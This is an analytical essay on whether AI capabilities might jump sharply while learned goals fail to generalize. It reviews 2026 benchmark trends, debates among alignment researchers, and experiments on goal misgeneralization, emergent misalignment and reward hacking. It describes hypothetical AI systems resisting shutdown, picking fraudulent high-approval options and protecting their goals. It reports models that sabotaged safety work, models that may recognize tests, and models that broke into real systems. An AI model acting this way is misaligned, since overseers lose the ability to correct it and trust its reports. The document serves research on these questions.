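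*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on unseen text from OpenAI's own code. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token, so lower is better. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year over the next nine months, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

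This is a faster trend rather than a break, and its size is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a speed-up of between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw proposes a mundane explanation for the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. OpenAI may have failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research and unused computing power in quick succession.

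Broad measures of ability show no matching change. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, did not turn upward when the loss did, and neither did METR's own index. Researchers at METR suggest, as Techkoll explains, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that OpenAI's models improved in loss and in their use of long outputs at different times. This would also fit the earlier years. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, while the models became far more useful. The loss figures are also weak evidence about generalization without targeted training, since pretraining trains models to predict text.

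ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out what to do. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup.

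Of the 2026 results, this one comes closest to what premise 1 predicts, because the test measures how well models handle unfamiliar situations. But it is a steep rise on one test, with no long earlier trend to compare it with. Developers could also practice on similar games once the format was public, so the scores don't establish that the skill appeared without targeted training. The 30-point difference between Astra's two results shows how much the software around a model can affect its score. Still, the gain is more than a scoring artifact. Whatever its source, models went from failing nearly all of the test to succeeding at most of it within eight months.

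Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a software flaw once it knows where the flaw is.

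The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 organizations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic was also funding the search with up to $100 million in credits. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The exploit result looks like a small break in one field. The benchmarks can't show how much of that break came from training on security tasks, and exploit writing is close to programming, which developers train for intensively. A break of seven months is also far smaller than the one in Soares's story.

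Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a model on trend can still bring huge jumps in what people can do with it. AISI's simulated attack is an example. Practical usefulness can also lag behind benchmark scores. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's tests. Narayanan (2026) reports in *What will be left for us to work on?* that models' reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years in which their accuracy shot up. By reliability he means such things as getting the same result each time and coping with small changes in the environment. A general reasoning ability that had emerged suddenly would probably have improved these too.

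AI progress so far has included accelerations and some modest breaks from trend, mostly in fields that developers had targeted, but no sudden gain across nearly all fields. This counts against the view that such a gain was likely at the capability levels models have already passed, but it is weaker evidence about levels they have not reached.

### Who relies on gradual progress, and why

Christiano made the classic case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone can build an AI system with an enormous effect on the world, someone will probably be able to build a slightly worse one. Many people would already want the worse one, so they would build and use it. He therefore expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. This is slow compared with an overnight takeover, but a four-year doubling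 still means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has usually grown.

His explanation of human evolution differs from Pope's. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for making and using technology, he wrote, so a small change in what it selected for could greatly improve that ability. AI developers already select constantly for usefulness, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain. This is a good reason to expect few easy jumps, though it assumes that developers know where to look. The years of stalled pretraining at OpenAI that gw describes suggest that a leading company can miss a substantial gain for some time.

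Christiano's expectation about the economy depends on people adopting new systems quickly. Yudkowsky, debating him in 2021, doubted that AI would speed up the economy much before it became dangerous, partly because regulation and other obstacles would slow its use. Narayanan, though far more optimistic than Yudkowsky, also expects slow adoption. He notes that factories took about 40 years to reorganize around electricity, and he expects adaptation to AI to take decades too. If they are right about adoption, AI abilities could grow gradually in the laboratory with little warning in economic statistics.

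*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not make large, discontinuous jumps when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. They support this assumption with conceptual arguments and two kinds of evidence: large discontinuities are uncommon in the history of technology, and AI performance has improved fairly steadily with more computation. The assumption lets them plan to test safety methods on each generation of models and find mistaken assumptions before the next one. A sharp left turn in the strict sense would undermine that plan.

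OpenAI changed its view more openly. *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) says the company used to see the arrival of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness." OpenAI reasoned that if progress is discontinuous, developers can only practice for the decisive moment, which means treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. It did this in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI's confidence in the continuous view came from releasing successive models and watching how people used and misused them. But Soares would expect the same experience before a sharp left turn, so it doesn't favor either view.

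In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on how fast successive AI systems should advance, with pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would agree not to pass certain levels of loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specified milestone. The proposal still treats progress as a series of systems, but it would make developers wait if safety research fell behind, instead of relying on them to learn enough from one system in time for the next.

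### Gradual in inputs, fast in time

Approximate continuity describes how ability changes with inputs, not how quickly those inputs grow. Progress can therefore be very fast even if ability rises smoothly with research effort, as long as research effort grows very fast. Shah and his co-authors allow that AI systems that automate research could greatly accelerate progress, and they expect that safety work would then need AI assistance to keep up.

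Suppose developers need six months to notice a fault, understand it and test a repair. If time horizons double every 7 months, the newest models can by then handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the models that revealed the fault could. If horizons double every 3.5 months, they can handle tasks 3.3 times as long. Progress is gradual in both cases, but with faster doubling, the repair has to work on a system that differs more from the one developers studied.

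The doubling time could shorten further if AI speeds up AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models do more research work, adding to total research progress and so producing more capable models. He thinks AI labor has already about doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of computing power. Todd had been more skeptical, judging that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Davidson regards a runaway loop as far from inevitable, because experiments need computing power and a shortage could still slow progress later.

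Limits like those Pachocki proposes are meant to keep AI progress at a pace safety researchers can handle. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that under a cap on loss alone, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them in their largest models. If a company later broke the agreement, or the limit rose all at once, the company could apply these discoveries together and quickly return to near the old trend. The paper therefore also favors limiting the search for better training methods, so that less unused progress builds up.

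## Why goals learned in training might not keep up with abilities

Premise 2 is that a system's alignment will not extend to new situations along with its abilities. This is surprising because gradient descent produces both in the same network. If a model learns to answer moral questions and chemistry questions in the same way, it is unclear why only the chemistry should carry over. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that a system will keep discovering its mistakes about chemistry after training ends, but has no similar way to discover that it has the wrong goal.

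### Why mistakes about facts are easier to correct

A false belief leads to wrong predictions and failed plans in any field. In the list that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and gradient descent then corrects whatever produced them. But a goal can match the intended one in every training case and differ from it elsewhere. Such a goal earns a perfect score in training, so gradient descent does not correct it.

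A perfect record in training doesn't determine how a system will judge new situations. If it has to judge ten new situations as good or bad, 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of judgments are consistent with that record. The same is true of ten new yes-or-no questions about chemistry, so the training record alone doesn't explain why goals might not keep up with abilities. The difference is that when a system acts on a wrong answer about chemistry, it fails at what it was trying to do, which gives it a reason to change its answer. If it acts on a goal its developers never intended, it may succeed at what it was trying to do, and then it has no such reason to change the goal.

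*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, gives two examples. In the first, flawed training data teach a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. The model later uses a wrong logarithm in code that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The simulation works badly, so the model finds the error and learns to distrust its habit. In the second, raters slightly favor flattery, and the model comes to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice the desire for dependence, but nothing like the failed simulation shows that the desire is a mistake. Depending on what else it values at the time, the model might drop the desire, keep it, or merge it with niceness into a new trait.

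The essay adds that many more kinds of training improve reasoning than instill good values. If developers accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, the model would still know more than before. Even a model that learns to deceive its raters becomes cleverer. But a similar mistake in training on values teaches the model the wrong values.

The essay's boldest claim is that a well-aligned model would often score worse in training than a badly aligned one. It would tell raters things they didn't want to hear. If it had something like human empathy, it might also spend effort wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems was a good use of its time, and a model with a stranger but more single-minded goal would outscore it. If this is right, training selects the wrong goals from the start, and there is no good alignment to preserve as abilities grow. The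 essay supports the claim with imagined cases, so it is more a reason to look for this effect in real training runs than to assume it.

### An attractor with a free parameter

Soares describes the same asymmetry using the physics concept of an attractor, which is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. For example, a ball released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. He thinks effective reasoning is an attractor for training because success at many tasks depends on the same simple logic, just as every correct count of apples depends on the laws of arithmetic.

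However, effective reasoning can serve almost any purpose. A route planner, for example, works equally well for every destination. Soares calls an AI system's goal a "free parameter" in this sense, and he sees no comparable attractor pulling it toward what the developers want.

If a goal is a free parameter, growing ability moves it neither toward the developers' intentions nor away from them. A system that had exactly the right goal before its abilities increased sharply could keep it. The argument therefore needs another premise, either that training leaves the goal slightly wrong or that something later shifts it away from what the developers intended. The Goodfire essay argues that training leaves the goal wrong, while Soares also names something that could shift it later.

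He expects instrumental incentives to defeat what he calls "alignment patches", which are restraints, such as accepting shutdown, that developers train into a system on top of its main goal. Suppose a system's training gives resisting shutdown a penalty of 10 points. While the system is weak, staying on would gain it only 2 points, so it lets the operators switch it off. Once it can accomplish far more with the extra time, staying on is worth 50 points, so it resists even though the penalty is still 10.

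Soares also compares such restraints to mistakes in arithmetic, which disappear as people learn to calculate properly. This suggests that a system thinking about its own motives might discard a restraint altogether. Either way, the argument only works if the system has aims that shutdown would frustrate, and Soares assumes that a highly capable system will have them. A system that cared only about finishing its current answer would gain little by avoiding shutdown.

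### A fixed goal that turns harmful

A goal can cause harm without changing. For example, a system might always pick the option that will get the most approval from its raters. The option's true value is how good the result really is for the raters.

| Option | Approval | True value | When the system can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | From the start |
| B | 3 | 3 | From the start |
| C | 9 | −10 | After its abilities grow |

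At first the system picks A, which is also the best option for the raters. Then it becomes able to do C, which might be a financial report so polished that nobody notices the fraud in it. It picks C, and the true value of its choice falls from 5 to −10. The system was maximizing approval all along. A system that maximized true value would have picked A both times, but nobody could have told the two apart from their choices before C became possible. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.

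Now suppose the system starts out maximizing true value, but further training or its own reflection replaces this goal with maximizing approval. It also ends up choosing C, but protecting its original goal from change would have kept it choosing A. The same protection would only preserve the fault in a system that maximized approval from the beginning. A well-meaning system has good reason to protect its goals, since a future version with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. But this helps only if the goals were right before options like C appeared.

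The example also assumes that training on approval produces a system that seeks approval. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects that step in the discussion of *Will capabilities generalise more*. He writes that people probably value positive feedback but are not in general reward optimizers. A system trained on approval might instead acquire several habits that used to earn approval, such as finishing its work and telling the truth, and the second habit would count against C. Those habits could still misgeneralize elsewhere, but the failure may be less complete than the table suggests.

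### Whether humans departed from reproductive fitness

Soares's main real-world example is human beings. Natural selection favored apes that left more copies of their genes, including the copies carried by relatives, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Apes couldn't reason about genes, so selection worked through drives such as hunger and lust. People now understand genetics, yet few use that knowledge to leave as many descendants as possible, and people have invented condoms so they can have sex without conceiving.

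In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food. He also asks whether you would agree to die if a being made from your atoms would then spread your genes as widely as possible. Anyone who cared only about fitness would accept both offers. A commenter with a background in evolutionary psychology agrees with Soares, and explains that since the late 1980s the field has treated people as having many separate adaptations for things like food, mates and kin, with no overall drive to maximize fitness.

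Soares separates this point from a more controversial one, that the future would go badly if an AI system valued goodness only in the way people value genetic fitness. People love their children, which seems close to valuing fitness, but most would still love them if the children gave up their genomes. Soares expects a small mismatch like this to grow once a system optimizes hard, as Goodhart's law suggests.

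Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that Soares criticizes a design detail while ignoring how well humans score on evolutionary success. If a typical great ape species scores 1, Cannell puts humans above 10,000. He adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs that died out, but they have found none.

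Several commenters replied that Cannell uses the wrong measure. Selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even when the population as a whole suffers. One commenter described a gene that helps its carriers but makes everybody reproduce less. Suppose, for illustration, that each animal without the gene leaves 1.05 − 0.2*p* offspring on average, where *p* is the share of the population that has the gene, and that each carrier leaves 10% more. When the gene is rare, the population grows by 5% a generation. Carriers always leave more offspring than the others, so the gene spreads until every animal has it. Each animal then leaves 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935 offspring on average, and the population shrinks by 6.5% a generation.

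Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, which limits genes of this kind. He added that his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure, since the AI disaster he compares with evolution would score zero and humans clearly score above zero.

Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023) takes a broader view, in which selection favors whatever continues to exist. Humanity does well by that standard and might one day spread to other galaxies. Commenters objected that this confuses the survival of a group with the success of individuals within it. One commenter's more damaging objection was that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that people pursue them. An AI system that killed everyone and colonized the galaxy would also meet Grace's standard. Developers want systems that do particular things for people, and a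 system's survival is no evidence that it will do them. This objection also weakens Cannell's case, because people who grow food and cure diseases for their own reasons will become numerous whether or not they care about their genes.

So the dispute depends partly on which human aim corresponds to fitness, and biology can't settle that, because natural selection never had intentions. Soares agrees that natural selection can't want anything, but he isn't reassured, because he suspects that an AI system might find human wishes just as incoherent and conclude that it can ignore them too.

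Pope objects to the comparison itself. Developers use "misgeneralization" to mean that one trained system behaves differently in a new environment. A person born today has been learning from her own brain's rewards and surprises since birth, in a world that already contained ice cream. She did not train on the savanna and then move to a city. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern people as two training runs of the same design on different data. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that the usual argument wrongly treats fitness as what evolution trained people to want. The drives that selection did install, such as a taste for sweet food, still motivate people, which Sotala counts as a sign that alignment can be robust.

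### A designer who returns after 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI system, and he replaces it with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar. She tests small groups of them in Africa until they behave as she hoped, and then she leaves. Ev stands for the AI developers, the drives for the reward signals they write, and a human lifetime for a training run.

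When Ev returns in 2025, the drives are still there, as Sotala says, but much of what people do with them would surprise her. She made people enjoy views from high places so that they would climb hills and spot food or danger. Some now satisfy that urge indoors by exploring the landscape of a Zelda game. Others take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them. Byrnes sees a general trend toward inventions that satisfy the innate drives more directly than anything in Ev's test environment did.

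Pope's objection does not defeat this version, because Ev knew that each new person would learn from scratch and still failed to foresee the result. Her people changed the world their descendants learned in. Byrnes acknowledges that the story does not show Ev would be unhappy. If people replaced their DNA with a sturdier artificial molecule, she might think it harmless or catastrophic, depending on what she had meant by fitness. She would have built the same humans either way. AI developers could likewise find that their instructions never settled a question they now care about a great deal.

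Ev also made her task harder by staying away for 100,000 years. Developers can watch their systems, examine their internals and correct them along the way. Byrnes calls this kind of supervision "a bigger deal" than testing beforehand, and his comparison of the two camps depends on it.

### The case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He starts from the fact that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Byrnes offers himself as an example, since he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If an AI system can learn preferences like that from people, its preferences will cover actions before it becomes able to perform them.

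Millidge's first piece of evidence is the reward model, the part of a training setup that learns to predict human ratings. It is often just a small addition to a large language model, sometimes a single layer, yet it works well enough to guide the whole model's training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper on fine-tuning, notes that the best results come from training a reward model on the data and then using it to train the main model, even though this can only lose information compared with using the data directly. The two-step method makes more sense if judging outputs is easier to learn than producing them.

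Complexity theory offers similar support, since checking a proof generally takes far less work than finding one. Millidge also argues from everyday life that people recognize a bad situation much more easily than they fix it. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it themselves. He thinks language models need almost no extra training to learn human values, because people write about them constantly.

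His remaining argument is that a system can handle doubts about value by being cautious. In the approval example, the system could subtract its margin of error from each estimate before choosing. If it estimates A's approval at 5, give or take 1, and C's at 9, give or take 8, then A scores 4, C scores 1, and the system picks A. Doubts about how to do something are harder to handle, because a system that avoids everything uncertain will never learn to do it. But caution protects the system only if its margins of error are large enough. If it wrongly put the margin for C at 2, C would score 7 and the system would pick C.

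These arguments make it likely that capable systems will know what people value, but they are less convincing on whether a system will act on that knowledge. The system in the approval example may understand that option C is fraud. Soares similarly argues that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetics. Millidge comes close to conceding this gap between knowing and acting when he says he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in a system that acts partly from learned habit. Option C is a weak spot in the reward model, and Millidge accepts that such weak spots can exist and that a stronger model will find them if developers train it against the reward model without restraint.

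Checking is also easy only when the checker can see what matters. A reader can check every step of a proof but can't see the consequences of a business plan by reading it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people can still understand current models' behavior by reviewing it directly. He expects it to be hard to make sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check.

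Pope reaches a similar conclusion to Millidge's by looking at how developers improve their systems. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better optimizers and more efficient training methods, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings. Giving a model a database to search might force developers to readjust its training from human feedback, but he regards that as ordinary engineering. He wants researchers to test such pairings, which they can already do. The list's weakness is that its advances were all fairly modest, and none gave a model a kind of option that its raters had never considered, as the sharp left turn is supposed to do.

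Pope is more worried about systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, since he thinks a model gets its values mostly from data and hardly at all from its architecture. He still considers the risk manageable because, in his view, training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. He admits that effects over many rounds are harder to predict. Experiments are needed to determine how similar the situations must be. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the benefit of one kind of alignment training faded as the tests became less like the training data.

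### How closely people supervise

Byrnes thinks the two camps are picturing different situations. Millidge and Pope picture an AI system that learns from people and can consult them when in doubt. Soares and Yudkowsky picture one that keeps learning by itself, through the loop of generating, selecting and accumulating ideas, and so keeps creating options that nobody has judged. In the approval example, a person who examined C before the system acted could correct C's rating from 9 to −10, and the system would go back to A. The two camps would then disagree mainly about whether anyone will examine C in time, and whether that person could recognize the fraud.

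People usually are there now, but Byrnes doesn't expect this to last. He allows that AI tools might make human researchers 50% more productive under close supervision. He thinks a tenfold gain would require systems that run the whole loop on their own, and companies will want the larger gain. The volume of AI output is already a problem. At an ordinary reading speed, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote in under four days. Supervisors can read summaries or have other models do the reading, but then they depend on the summaries being honest and complete.

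Byrnes also doubts that obedience would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though, in his view, the risk of a leak far outweighs the benefits. An AI system that simply followed human preferences would help with that research. One that talked governments out of it would be relying on its own judgment of what is good. Millidge's argument rests on systems learning what people already prefer, so it offers little evidence about whether that judgment would be sound. Developers could avoid the problem, in what Byrnes calls a cop-out, by giving AI systems social and moral drives like those of people and accepting whatever the systems come to want, much as each generation of parents hands the world to its children. That would mean giving up on alignment with anyone's present intentions.

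If people do step back, the outcome depends on whether a good motive survives the system's own discoveries. Optimists assume that a system will apply its inventiveness to its assigned task, such as designing a protein, and leave its own motives alone. According to Byrnes, Soares replies that a system can't make real discoveries without thinking about its own thinking, and that this leads it to reconsider what it wants. Holden Karnofsky, who debated the point with Soares in 2023, was not persuaded. Neither side has shown that its assumption is true, and Byrnes, who leans toward pessimism overall, describes this step as "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". He would want to know how a particular system learned to make discoveries before saying anything stronger.

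## What experiments and incidents show about how alignment training carries over

Nobody has observed a sharp left turn, but researchers can train a system in one setting, move it to another and check whether it still pursues the intended goal. They did this first with game-playing agents and later with language models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added evidence from outside the laboratory when they disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

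### Game-playing agents that kept their skills and missed the goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

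In a second game, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had given it no way to tell whether color or shape mattered. A third game rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so looking for keys was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half the keys were useless for earning reward, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest.

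To call this a wrong goal, one has to rule out plain incompetence. Langosco and colleagues do so by comparing two explanations of an agent's path *τ*. One is that it was pursuing some reward *R*, and the other is that it was following some fixed rule *d* with no goal:

*A*(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)  and  *D*(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*),

where *η* is the prior probability of each reward or rule. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and *A* is larger than *D* on average. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had −log *A* = 14.1 and −log *D* = 30, so the first explanation fits far better. For an agent that simply got stuck, the figures were 72 and 69. Nobody can compute these sums for large environments, so in the other games the researchers inferred the goal from behavior.

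Even in CoinRun, the agent's "goal" is a simplification, because one training run produced two components with different wrong goals. One component estimates how promising a situation is, and the other chooses actions. The first gave its highest estimates just beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

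Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But the researchers knew they had to vary the coin's position, while developers preparing for the transition would have to vary features of situations that nobody has thought of yet. The agents also gained no new abilities between training and test, so the experiments show that competence can carry over without the goal, but not that growing competence makes a goal fail.

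### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can change a language model's behavior much more widely than the training data would suggest. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model's answers to questions on unrelated subjects then sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

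Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate, 20%, came from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and compared each model trained on flawed code with a copy trained on secure code. In one of their 240 test prompts, the model completes a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on flawed code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

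The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Those two have more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and across all 13 models the effect tended to be stronger in larger ones, with a correlation of 0.67. This is some evidence against the hope that larger models will generalize more sensibly, although 13 models are a small sample.

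Schreiber and Goldstein also saved each model every five steps during a run of about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 with almost no change in its other behavior. Then its alignment scores fell sharply. In five of the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. The measured onset may lag the real one, because Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as safe until the difference between the two copies is statistically significant, which can take some time if the decline is gradual. Still, a developer who checked this DeepSeek model at step 8 would have seen a new skill and no sign of the misalignment that a few more steps of training would cause.

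Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to train a model on a narrow task without making it broadly misaligned. They tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a run that matched the original's training loss and stayed better aligned. They could predict how badly a model would do on particular questions from its internal activity before the narrow training, so the misalignment seems to spread along a structure the model already has.

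Researchers disagree about what that structure is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: the training strengthens a misaligned persona that was already in the model, the model infers a bad intention from the data, or the cause lies in the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes explanations that depend on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals, and instead examines how similar the training data and the test questions look to the original model. The measured rate of misalignment can also change a lot when a different judge scores the same answers.

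The available remedies reduce the effect but may leave some of it hidden. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three mitigations that developers use in practice lowered the rate of misalignment, but certain prompts, some of them entirely harmless, could still bring it out. Early stopping had a similar weakness in Qwen3-235B, one of the two large models. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped version behaved much like the fully trained one.

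### Learning to cheat on rewards

Developers don't train commercial models on flawed code as an experiment, but they do use reinforcement learning on many tasks, some of which have loopholes. A model is reward hacking when it earns its reward through a loophole, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack can lead to broad misalignment. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), MacDiarmid's team gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks and then trained them on tasks that could be hacked. The models learned to exploit the tasks, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

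Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training to do the very thing they don't want, helped. Models trained this way are less likely to misbehave later when the instruction is absent, probably because cheating with permission is weak evidence of what kind of character the model is playing. Ordinary fine-tuning afterward worked less well. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites the same Anthropic study as evidence that it did not fix the behavior beyond chat-like situations, so a model could behave well in conversation and still misbehave when it worked as an agent.

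### Whether good traits spread as well

Emergent misalignment is also evidence against one form of premise 2, that alignment training only teaches a model what to do in situations like its examples. Training on bad examples affects a model's behavior beyond their subject matter, so training on good examples may too.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested how alignment training carries over. They wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as honesty, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and used them for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. A second model had the same amount of training without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

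In a stricter version, the 5% came only from conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. The gains depended on the reward, since the same mixed-subject conversations produced no significant gains when the researchers rewarded general helpfulness instead.

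The trained model also refused more requests (2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chats), but it still did better on the questions that both models answered. A greater worry is that it may have learned to recognize tests. On 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, it beat the other model on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Some of the benefit therefore carries over to ordinary use, though it may be smaller there than the headline figure.

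The effect also appears in smaller models and with methods other than OpenAI's. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to be helpful but not to be safe. They trained copies on 500 examples about a single kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts, mixed with 500 ordinary helpful answers. The copies became safer in general, even on categories of harm that the researchers had removed from the data.

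Each copy's examples followed one of four written constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty, virtue or obedience to humans. The constitutions that did best after training on all kinds of harm did not always do best on tests that differed from the training data. A developer who tunes a technique empirically, by picking the method that scores best on familiar cases, may therefore pick one that generalizes poorly to unfamiliar ones.

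### Whether good traits last

A trait that spreads could still disappear as the model learns other things. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned both their model and a copy from before its reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Test | Fall without the earlier training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
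| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the comparison model, but the harm spread much less to its other behavior. However, the comparison model had received none of the reinforcement learning, including the 95% that wasn't devoted to good traits. A large amount of any reinforcement learning might make a model's behavior harder to change, which could also explain the result.

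Training on harmless material can also weaken alignment. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models trained on a further 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material scored lower on tests of values than before, and the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Models that had been trained on the desired values from the start still scored higher than the others on the values tests, but they were not clearly more resistant to the jailbreaks. Mixing 3,000 of the old safety examples into the chemistry material brought the jailbreak success rate back to about 2%.

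*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses a toy simulation to show why replaying old examples helps. Small networks first learn restraint from simulated people, then enter an environment that rewards only finishing the task. Networks that learned only from their latest experience went from breaking the rules less than 1% of the time to almost always. A network that kept training on its whole history still almost never broke them. But replay also preserves bad behavior learned early. When 2,000 rounds of task-only reward came before 20,000 rounds with people, the network with full replay still broke the rules about 10% of the time, close to the first stage's share of its history.

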